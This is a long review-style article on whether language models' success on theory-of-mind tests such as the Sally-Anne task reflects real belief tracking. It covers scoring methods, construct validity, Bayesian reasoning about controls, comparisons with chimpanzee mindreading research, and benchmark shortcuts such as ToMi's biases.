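# Distinguishing benchmark performance from underlying representation in tests of social reasoning in language models

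## Theory-of-mind tests and how language models take them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. Someone who watches a friend search the wrong drawer and thinks "she doesn't know I moved the keys" is using theory of mind. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term to psychology in a 1978 paper about chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists soon adopted it to study children.

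Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass many of the tests that psychologists designed to detect theory of mind in children. Researchers disagree about what a pass shows. A model might keep track of what a character believes, exploit some regularity in the test items, or have learned the test during training. Each of these can produce the same answer, so the disagreement depends on exactly what the tests ask and how a model takes them.

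### False-belief tasks

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most work on theory of mind in machines relied on false-belief tasks. In these tasks, the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief and not on the real state of the world. The belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly without considering it. If Sally correctly believes that her marble is in the basket, a child who ignores what she believes and just reports where the marble is will still predict her behaviour correctly.

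Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first widely used task of this kind in 1983. It concerned a boy, Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out playing. Two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it for children with autism, and their version, with two dolls called Sally and Anne, became the standard one. Psychologists call it the unexpected-transfer task. In writing, a short item runs like this:

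> Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves the room. While Sally is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in the box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will Sally look for it first?

The answer is the basket. Leslie (2000) notes that to reach it, a child must consider both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task also requires abilities that aren't specific to reasoning about minds, since a child must follow two characters through a story and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Experimenters therefore add control questions (Where is the marble really? Where did Sally put it?) and often exclude from the results any child who gets these wrong.

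Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks and found that children go from below chance to above chance during the preschool years. Guessing between two containers would be right half the time, but three-year-olds typically do worse because they consistently follow a wrong rule and name the box, where the marble actually is.

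Someone can also pass the item above without considering what Sally saw, by following a fixed rule such as always naming the place where she left the marble or assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. True-belief controls guard against this by changing the story just enough to make Sally's belief correct. The versions below adapt the Sally item using controls that later became common in work on language models.

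| Version | Change to the story | Where is the marble? | Where will Sally look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | None | Box | Basket |
| Reversed false belief | Basket and box trade places throughout | Basket | Box |
| Sally present | Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble | Box | Box |
| Sally informed | Anne tells Sally about the move, and Sally believes her | Box | Box |
| No transfer | Anne plays with the marble and puts it back in the basket | Basket | Basket |

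Reversal alone is a weak check. The original story mentions the basket twice and the box once, so the rule "name the container mentioned more often" gives the right answer both before and after the containers are swapped. The rule fails when Sally stays in the room, because she sees the object moved to the box and will look for it there.

The other classic task, unexpected contents, uses a misleading label instead of a moved object. In the usual version for children, an experimenter shows a child a Smarties tube, asks what is in it, and opens it to reveal pencils. *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* describes the two questions that follow: what the child first thought was inside, and what the child's mother, who has not seen the pencils, will think. Four-year-olds mostly say sweets, while three-year-olds tend to say pencils. In the text version familiar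 from research on language models, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, doesn't look inside, and reads the label, so Sam should expect chocolate. In the true-belief controls, Sam opens the bag first, the label is accurate, or a cousin phones to tell Sam what is inside.

Both tasks have second-order versions, which ask what one character believes about another character's belief. Suppose Sally peeps back through the window and sees Anne move the marble, and Anne doesn't notice. Sally will now look in the box, but *Anne thinks* Sally will look in the basket, so the correct answer to "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is the basket. Wrong answers are hard to interpret because they would be right for simpler questions. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* points out, for a story of the same shape, that the wrong answer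 correctly says both where the object is and where the other character will look. A child who says "box" may have reasoned only about Sally's mind, or may not have reasoned about minds at all. In an older story, which *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* used with autistic children, two characters separately learn that an ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The child is asked where the first character thinks the second will go for ice cream, and the correct answer is the park.

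### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a network that reworks the vector at each position separately. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

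When a language model completes the sentence "Sally will look for the marble in the", the information that decides between "basket" and "box" must be present in the activations at the final "the" by the last layer. Information from the story can reach that position only through attention heads. The model's design includes no dedicated place for Sally's belief. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts text well, and any representation of her belief would be a by-product of that process. A representation here means an internal state that carries information about the belief and that the model uses to produce its answers.

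### Putting the question to a model

The most direct test uses those probabilities. The experimenter supplies the story and the unfinished sentence and compares the two continuations that matter:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log \frac{P(\text{basket} \mid \text{story})}{P(\text{box} \mid \text{story})}$$

A positive value means the model favours the basket. If it gives "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the log-odds about 1.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over all other words. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recounts how Sean Trott and colleagues measured GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in this way. Because the measure is graded, it registers a slight lean towards the box that a right-or-wrong score would hide. But it depends only on the ratio, so it can favour the basket even when the model gives both words a very low probability.

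When a model's probabilities aren't available, an experimenter can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting how often each completion appears. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), drawing 1,000 completions of a prompt. In one story, someone moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. GPT-4 completed "John will look for the cat in the" with "basket" 99.4% of the time.

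Many benchmarks instead offer a choice of written options. This makes marking trivial and fixes the chance level, at 50% for two options and 25% for four, but a model may tend to pick whichever option comes first. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) checked its two-option items for this position bias and found that most models were robust to it. It also swapped the labels on containers and contents. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that the score depends only on the final option, so it is hard to tell whether the model understood the question.

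Free answers give the experimenter more information but are harder to mark. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether "in the room" counts as an answer to "Where will Sally look?" Some benchmarks use another language model to mark the answers, and Chen and colleagues note that the marks may then depend on that model's own theory of mind.

The probability of success by chance also depends on what counts as a success. Each of Kosinski's tasks had eight stories: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. Each story had one question about the facts and one about the character's belief, and under Kosinski's strict scoring, a model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to solve the task. A model that guessed every answer by coin flip would solve a task once in 65,536 attempts on average. One that understood the facts perfectly but guessed the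 beliefs would solve it once in 256. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a high score under this scheme, but a systematic rule that happens to fit all eight stories could still explain one.

Performance can also depend on whether the model may write before it answers. In a chain of thought, a model first produces intermediate text such as "Sally left before Anne moved the marble, so she still thinks it is in the basket." That text becomes part of the model's input, so the last step takes little more than copying the answer from it. Keller and Eisenmann describe reasoning models, which developers train to produce such text before every reply, and report that it improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations. Researchers can also prompt a model to write such text. SimToM, a technique that Chen and colleagues review, raises scores by having the model first pick out the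 events a given character knows about and then answer from that shortened story. But the researcher has then supplied the key idea, that a character's knowledge depends on what the character witnessed, so a pass is weaker evidence that the model would have applied that idea unprompted.

### The results that opened the debate

In early 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 40% of a set of false-belief tasks and its successor from January 2022 solved about 70%. Nobody had set out to build this ability. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, soon showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail, and Kosinski revised the tasks and added the true-belief controls.

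The revised study, which is the version people now cite, tested 11 models on 40 newly written tasks, half of them unexpected transfer and half unexpected contents. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories, to lower the risk that a model had seen them in training. The smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. The last GPT-3 model, from November 2022, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT each solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 contents tasks and 12 of the 20 transfer tasks, or 75% overall.

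The change in that last GPT-3 model's score between versions is at least as informative as the headline result. The model solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after flaws in the stories were corrected, and 20% once true-belief controls were also added. So on two thirds of the tasks where it could identify a character's false belief, it could not reliably identify a true one. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75% with both changes.

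Kosinski put GPT-4 level with six-year-old children on false-belief tasks. The figures for children come from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues and give the average share of false-belief questions answered correctly, usually by children who had already passed the control questions. GPT-4 had to get sixteen answers right to earn a single point, so if anything it was scored more strictly than the children. The comparison shows that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on this kind of question, but not that it had their social understanding.

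Kosinski considered three explanations: that models recalled similar stories from training, that they used language patterns that give the answer away, and that they tracked what the characters believed. He allowed that recall and language patterns probably explain some of the answers, but argued that they are less plausible as a full explanation when a model must respond differently to eight closely matched stories. That argument is strong, but his argument from correlated scores is weaker. Scores on the two types of task correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which he took to suggest a single underlying factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs. But the models varied enormously in size and several scored zero on every task, and in such a group scores on almost any two language tests would correlate. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues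 (2025) replied that researchers should rule out other explanations, such as associative learning, much as students of animal behaviour have had to.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five tests. Besides false belief, the tests covered irony, hints, "strange stories" in which characters say things they don't literally mean, and faux pas, where a speaker gives offence without realising it. Each model took each test 15 times in separate chats, and the researchers marked the written answers by the rules psychologists use for people.

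People and models all scored at or near the maximum on false-belief tests, both on published items and on new ones with the same logic. GPT-4 scored higher than the human sample on irony, hints and strange stories, but well below it on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on faux pas, although it was the weakest model on the other tests.

Both of the odd faux pas scores were misleading. The key question asks whether the speaker knew the offending fact, and the correct answer is always no. GPT-4 failed mostly by replying that the story didn't say, but it could make the inference. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, it chose correctly every time. LLaMA2-70B succeeded largely because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. It answered much the same when a remark implied that the speaker did know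 as when the remark gave no clue.

Strachan and colleagues also suggest a reason why false-belief tasks might be easier for a model than for a child. To answer for Sally, a child has to suppress their own knowledge of where the marble is, while a model with no viewpoint of its own may have nothing to suppress. If so, the task requires less of a model than of a child, and the ages at which children pass are a poor way to measure a model's ability.

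The classic tasks no longer separate strong models from one another. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 made no errors on first- or second-order Sally-Anne stories, though the paper cautions that models may have learned the general pattern of such a famous test. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) starts from models' success on such tasks and treats how they achieve it as the open problem. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of the continuing dispute to the use of one term for two different questions: whether a model gives the answers people give, and whether it computes them the way people do.

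## What a test score does and does not show about internal representation

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues put their two questions in symbols. Let A be the behaviour that a reader observes, such as Sally walking straight to the basket, and let M be the mental state the reader attributes to her, such as the belief that the marble is there. Some computation f takes the reader from one to the other:

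$$f(A) = M$$

A language model that reads the same story reaches an attribution M′ by its own computation f′. A benchmark compares M′ with M, item by item, but the score doesn't directly measure whether f′ resembles f. Most false-belief questions run in the opposite direction, from what Sally saw to what she will do, but their scores don't directly measure how the model reaches its answers either.

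Hu and colleagues draw an analogy with multiplication. Imagine a program that looks up products in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, its engineers add the correct product so that it never fails on that problem again. Its score rises, even though it never multiplies anything. Developers may be doing something similar when they update a language model on published test items it has failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". Most adults also recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without working it out, so one right answer doesn't show which method even a person used. Telling recall from calculation requires a problem like 4,617 × 283, whose answer hardly anyone has memorised.

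Another example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and sets them in front of a mirror. If they reach for their own forehead rather than the reflection, they count as recognising themselves. An engineer could build a robot with a single rule, which is to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself. Nor would it make the test useless for children, because nobody supposes that children follow such a rule. A test can work well for one population and badly for another that has different ways of passing it. Psychologists designed false-belief tasks for children, who had not read millions of stories as language models have.

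When researchers say that a model "has" theory of mind, Hu and colleagues argue, they may be making any of three claims, each of which includes the one before:

1. The model attributes the same mental states as people do (M′ = M).
2. It does so by the same computation (f′ = f).
3. That shared computation is theory-like, meaning that it contains a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions and runs it backwards, from an action to its likely mental causes.

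People may not fit the third description. Psychologists have also proposed that people imagine making the other person's decision themselves, or that they infer a mental attribute directly from visible features of behaviour. Representing Sally's belief takes more than answering correctly, but it does not require thinking as people do. A model might track her belief by some means that no human uses, a possibility the list leaves out. It would then fall short of the second claim without relying on a shortcut.

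Hu and colleagues want tests to target computations, because a list of social behaviours would be endless. They point to AGENT, a benchmark in which a model may learn from scenes where a character crosses a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on scenes where the character can go through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. Both sets of scenes rely on the principle that people avoid needless effort.

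### The case for stopping at behaviour

Some researchers see no reason to go beyond matching answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* follows Alan Turing in treating acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. This view has much in its favor. People credit a friend with understanding others without examining the friend's brain. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a delicate email cares whether it can anticipate the recipient's reaction, not how it does so. And if two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, the difference between them could never matter to anyone who deals with them.

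People who hold this view need not accept a benchmark score at face value. The same paper adds that we can still sensibly call a model's understanding unreal, because the lack of understanding will show in its responses. If the red dot is on the robot's chest, the robot will still reach for its forehead. A behaviourist can dismiss the robot on that evidence alone. They can also ask that a model act sensibly on what it says about other people, which it may fail to do even when its answers are right.

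The behaviourist's claim is about *reliable* behaviour, so it covers situations that no finite test has tried. Success on the test may not extend to them. A lookup table, for example, agrees with a real multiplier on every product in the table but has no answer for any other. Knowing something about f′ helps to tell which extensions are safe, so even a person who cares only about behaviour has a reason to ask how the model produces it.

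### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same gap when they test people. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three philosophical accounts of construct validity. A theory-of-mind test would have to meet quite different requirements under each.

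Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding. It requires that the ability exist and that differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. For a language model, this means that something inside the model tracks what characters believe, and that the model scores well because of it. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess theory of mind as an inner attribute, and because researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as addition. The objection is fair against causal claims about theory of mind as a whole, but weaker against a narrower claim, such as the claim that a model stores where Sally thinks the marble is and uses that information to answer. An experimenter can test this claim by changing the stored information and seeing whether the answer changes.

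Under Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, researchers validate the conclusion someone draws from a score. Suppose a company concludes from a model's high score on a false-belief test that the model will notice when a customer has misread a bill. The company needs evidence for that step, such as data showing that models with higher scores notice such mistakes more often. Freiesleben objects that this account gives little help in saying what theory of mind is, and so what the test should contain.

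Freiesleben favours the oldest of the three, the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. It defines an ability by a network of relations to other abilities and to observable results. Researchers should draw up this network before they write the test. They can then check the scores against it in two ways. Convergent evidence consists of correlations where the theory predicts them. For example, two independently written false-belief benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and both should correlate somewhat with tests of hints or faux pas. Discriminant evidence consists of low correlations where the theory predicts none. If a false-belief benchmark ranks models in exactly the same order as a test of memory for long texts, it may be measuring memory.

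When benchmark scores don't match what the theory predicts, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. Work by Strachan and colleagues supports this advice, because they traced misleading scores on a faux pas test to the models' answering habits.

Differences in model size can produce convergent correlations on their own, and may have done so between Kosinski's two types of task. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the "abilities" standard psychological methods identify in such data often just reflect model size. Discriminant evidence can help detect this problem. If false-belief scores correlate as strongly with arithmetic as with hints, the correlation with hints isn't evidence of a shared social ability. Kearns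 proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than the existing methods based on size.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* describes two further conditions for individual tasks. The mental state in question must differ from the test-taker's own, and no process simpler than theory of mind should be able to account for success. Few tasks meet the second condition perfectly, since some simpler process will nearly always succeed some of the time. The more often it does, the weaker a pass is as evidence of theory of mind.

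### How far a pass moves the odds

Suppose there are only two possibilities. The model is either a belief tracker (T), which works out what the character believes, or a shortcut user (S), which follows some rule that happens to fit many items. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{pass})}{P(S \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid T)}{P(\text{pass} \mid S)}$$

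The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. The pass rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Type of item | Belief tracker passes | Shortcut user passes | One pass multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by | Ten independent passes multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
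| Item with a control for the shortcut | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 613 |
| Controlled item that is also hard for other reasons | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 6.2 |

Someone who thinks it 50% likely that a model tracks beliefs should raise that to about 51% after seeing it pass one ordinary item, and only to 63% after ten. After ten passes on items with the control, they should be at 99.8%, and even a sceptic who began at 100 to 1 against belief tracking should be at about 6 to 1 in favour. All of the extra evidence comes from the shortcut user doing worse on the controlled items, because the belief tracker does no better on them than on the ordinary ones.

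A single failure on a controlled item divides the odds that the model tracks beliefs by ten, so nine passes and one failure multiply those odds by 32, compared with 613 for ten passes. This assumes that a belief tracker would almost never fail the item. If the item also requires something besides belief tracking, such as knowing that one can see through clear plastic, a belief tracker may fail it often, and a failure is then very weak evidence that the model doesn't track beliefs.

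The figure of 613 is 1.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is legitimate only if the items are independent. More exactly, once we have fixed which kind of model we are dealing with, passing one item must not make passing the next any more likely. Shortcuts tend to break this condition. Suppose the shortcut user has one of two rules, with equal probability. One rule fits this family of items and passes 90% of them, and the other doesn't and passes 10%. The average pass rate is still 0.50, as in the table. But the chance of passing all ten is now

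$$0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.174$$

while a belief tracker's chance is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.599. Ten passes then multiply the odds by only 3.4. If the ten items are so alike that any model must pass all of them or none, they count as a single item, and the factor is 1.9.

Freiesleben lists the usual statistical requirements for a test: the items should be an independent or at least representative sample of the task, the test-takers should not have had access to them, and there should be enough of them. In practice, test items are sometimes variations on a single story, and even a thousand items generated from one template are a poor sample of the task. A model that was trained on the items can also pass the controlled versions as easily as the ordinary ones.

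The calculation also compares only the two candidates that went into it. A control for shortcuts may yield a likelihood ratio close to 1 when the alternative is a model that has memorised the answers. The same is true when comparing a model that tracks beliefs as people do with one that tracks them in a very different way, because both would pass.

### Minds or behaviour in chimpanzees

Comparative psychologists have had this argument about chimpanzees for decades. *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) presents the philosopher Robert Lurz's formulation of the two positions. On the mindreading hypothesis, chimpanzees have concepts such as seeing and believing, and apply them to others to predict their behaviour. On the behaviour-reading hypothesis, chimpanzees lack such concepts and rely on what they know about the links between behaviour and the observable environment.

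Experiments in which chimpanzees competed for food show why performance and internal representation are hard to separate. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello placed a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a room, and an experimenter hid food in one of two cups between them. The low-ranking animal went for the food more readily when its rival hadn't watched the hiding. In another version, one dominant chimpanzee watched the hiding, but a different one then competed for the food. If the low-ranking animal became bolder, Hare and colleagues reasoned, it must have understood that the new rival didn't know where the food was.

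Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that the animal needed only to register that Joe, but not Mary, had been present and facing the food, and to know that animals who were present tend to go after food. It did not need to represent what Joe or Mary knew. Povinelli and Vonk argued that better controls could not solve the problem, because even an animal that reasons about minds must infer what others know from some observable cue, and that cue alone might be enough to predict what happens next.

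Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the argument using s for the observable situation, cs for the other animal's cognitive state and b for its behaviour.

$$\text{mindreading: } s \to cs \to b \qquad\qquad \text{behaviour reading: } s \to b$$

Anyone who can predict behaviour by inferring a mental state from observable cues also knows which cues go with which behaviour, so a sceptic can redescribe any success as behaviour reading. Halina accepts this but denies that it is a special problem for research on animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel had pointed out that whenever a theoretical term links two observations, one can in principle delete the term and link the observations directly. Mindreaders always have to start from observable cues, so none could meet a demand to exclude every possible behavioural rule.

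In Halina's view, a *collection* of experiments can count as evidence when the cues differ and only the mental state stays the same. John Stuart Mill called this the method of agreement. For example, chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see food when the rival faces away, when its eyes are closed, and when its eyes are open but an opaque barrier blocks its view. These situations have no obvious visible feature in common, but in all of them the rival can't see the food.

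In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, Povinelli (2020) was not persuaded that chimpanzees' behaviour shows they have a concept of seeing. He writes that everyone agrees they behave *as if* they understood seeing, which he calls a functional-level description. Whether a concept of seeing helps produce that behaviour is a question about the representational level. Hu and colleagues draw almost exactly the same distinction between matching answers and matching computations. Povinelli also argues that test situations are never new in the way that matters, because chimpanzees have already formed abstract categories of behaviour from a lifetime of experience. His own chimpanzees had given him reason for caution. They immediately begged from a person facing them and not from one facing away, but when both people faced them, they begged as often from someone with a blindfold over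 the eyes as from someone with a blindfold over the mouth.

Povinelli is right about any single experiment, but his argument is weaker against a varied collection of experiments. Behaviour reading accounts for every result only because its defenders may choose the rule after seeing the result. A hypothesis that could have accommodated any outcome didn't predict this one in particular, so in Bayesian terms the outcome supports it less than a hypothesis that did. For a fair comparison, defenders of behaviour reading would have to say in advance which rules chimpanzees have. Halina similarly objects that behaviour reading, as sceptics present it, yields no new predictions.

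Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that might settle the matter. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one person in each. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people in buckets behave, because she has never seen any before. She must be drawing on her own experience of seeing.

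Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined this idea with a false-belief task. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a cloth barrier up close. It was opaque for about half of the apes and see-through for the rest, but the two versions looked identical from a distance. All then watched the same video, in which a man sees an object go into one of two boxes and hides behind the barrier while someone moves the object and then takes it away. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the others looked at both boxes about equally. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but was based on 30 apes, and the groups did not differ in where they looked first.

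This is good evidence against simple behavioural rules, though not conclusive. An ape might have learned that the opaque barrier blocks the straight line between a face and an object, and might use that line to predict where the man will search without considering what he sees. Lurz raised this objection to many earlier experiments. In *Mindreading Animals* (2011) he recommended tests that involve illusions, where something looks different to someone from how it really is. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) still describes distinguishing mindreading from behaviour reading as one of the main obstacles in non-verbal tests.

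For a language model, the observable cues are words. A model may get from "Sally leaves the room" to "she will look in the basket" by representing her belief, or directly, through a pattern learned from thousands of stories. Povinelli's point about a lifetime of experience applies even more strongly here, since a model's training text contains far more social situations than any chimpanzee will meet. But Halina's point applies too. A model that represents beliefs has to derive them from words, so its dependence on wording doesn't prove that it lacks such representations. Her method is also easy to use with models. An experimenter can vary whether Sally is out of the room, asleep, blindfolded or misinformed, and check whether the model treats all of these as reasons for her not to know about the move. With a model, though not usually with a chimpanzee, the experimenter can also look directly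 for an internal representation of Sally's belief.

### What a claim of representation needs

Halina adopts the sceptics' definition of mindreading, under which a mindreader produces and uses an internal variable that carries information about someone else's cognitive state. The definition doesn't require a humanlike concept of belief, and it is specific enough that a researcher could look for such a variable in a neural network.

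The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), offers criteria for doing so. She says that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three conditions:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

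In the Sally story, the property is where Sally thinks the marble is. Carrying information about that property is, by itself, a weak requirement for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of information, with examples such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Smoke carries that information whether or not anything uses it. Information about Sally's belief is bound to be present somewhere in a language model, because the words of the story determine what she believes, and any activations that preserve the words also preserve that information.

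Harding proposes to test whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations while leaving them otherwise unchanged. If the model was using the information about Sally's belief, its performance should get worse. If it was instead choosing the container that the story mentions more often, its answers shouldn't change, however clearly the activations encoded her belief.

Sally's belief is false, but a model that encodes it as "basket" has represented it correctly. The model misrepresents her belief if it encodes it as "box" and then treats her as someone who will look there. Philosophers disagree about whether the capacity to misrepresent needs to be a separate condition for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which concerns models' own beliefs, treats the condition as redundant for that purpose. *Representation in large language models* (2025)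 also omits it, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own.

The same paper's more consequential objection is that Harding defines representation relative to a particular task. An internal state that counts as representing Sally's belief in one set of stories might not play that role in others, and then it would explain very little. Showing that a model represents beliefs therefore requires more than showing that a state carries information about them and that the model uses it. The same kind of state should also play the same role when the marble is replaced by a mislabelled hard drive, when Sally is replaced by a night-shift nurse, and when she misses the change because she was asleep. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* has a comparable requirement, uniformity, under which a model must represent truth consistently across different subjects.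 How widely the representation must apply is a matter of degree, and someone who has tested it only on stories about moved objects should limit the claim to those stories.

These criteria are as useful for interpreting failures as successes. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Sally will look in the box. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model represented her belief incorrectly. If its activations encode her belief as "box", it did. If they encode "basket" and the model would normally use that information, the error arose later, perhaps because the question was confusing or because the marble's real location overrode her belief.

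## Shortcuts that solve social reasoning items

A shortcut is a way to answer a set of items correctly without the ability they are meant to test. Designers introduce shortcuts by accident when the stories they write, or generate by the thousands with a program, share a few patterns that happen to correlate with the correct answers.

### How shortcuts get into a test

Many large sets of false-belief stories come from templates. A program picks names, a room, an object and some containers at random and fits them into a fixed order of events. The random names make the stories look varied, but a rule doesn't have to depend on them. If one character always leaves right after the object first appears, and the question is always about that character, the rule "name the first container" always gives the right answer.

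One answer can also be correct much more often than the others. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found that "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of the questions in ExploreToM, a large set of machine-generated stories, and "no" to only 4%. A model that replied "yes" to every yes-or-no question would get about 85% of them right. A model can similarly exploit wording when the correct option tends to be longer than the others or to share more words with the story.

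Everyday expectations are harder to spot because they aren't in the text. Suppose someone moves a fork from the kitchen to the bathroom while its owner is out. The owner will look in the kitchen, but forks are usually in kitchens, so a model could answer correctly without reading the story. If someone instead moves the fork from the bathroom to the kitchen, the same expectation gives the wrong answer.

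### ToMi and the "Clever Hans" tests

In 2019, Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that regularities in the existing question-answering sets let a system solve them without theory of mind. Their replacement, ToMi, was an influential early attempt to fix this. It mixes in irrelevant sentences and leaves out or repeats information, so that a system can no longer predict the answer from a familiar opening. They also scored answers jointly, so a lucky guess on one question earned no credit if another answer about the same story was wrong. Systems that had done well on the older sets failed on ToMi.

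The repair helped, but an overall score on ToMi could still be misleading. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 answered 70% of ToMi's questions correctly but only 46% of those about false beliefs, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between a story's two containers. Easier questions about facts and true beliefs had raised the overall score.

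Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, but he was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without realising. Shapira and colleagues looked for something similar in language models by testing 15 of them on six tasks and comparing their scores with a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On TriangleCOPA, which has short stories about moving shapes, the best model scored 96% and the baseline 52%. On questions about what follows from sentences like "John knows that Ann thinks there is milk in the kitchen", no model beat the baseline's 63%. On faux pas stories, where a model had to answer every question about a story correctly to get credit, the best model scored 27% and the baseline 30%.

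Shapira and colleagues compared GPT-4's performance on two sets of stories built on the same unexpected-transfer task. It scored 87% on Kosinski's original false-belief stories but 20% on ToMi stories that they had reworded as sentences to complete. Excluding second-order questions raised the ToMi score to 52%. They concluded that GPT-4 was recognising the Sally-Anne pattern rather than working out what anyone thought. The gap is real but probably exaggerated. ToMi's sentences are clumsy ("The boots is in the bathtub") and full of distractions, which could trip up a model that does track beliefs. The 20% score is also far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so it probably counts a story as correct only if the model answers several questions about it correctly.

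Their hand-written set of altered stories gives stronger evidence. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly in the original transfer stories, and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object sat *on* a container, where the character could see it, instead of in it. An older model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two alterations. A model answering at random should have been right about half the time. A score of zero would be expected from a model that follows a rule such as "the character is mistaken", although GPT-4 also sometimes gave replies like "both", which count as wrong.

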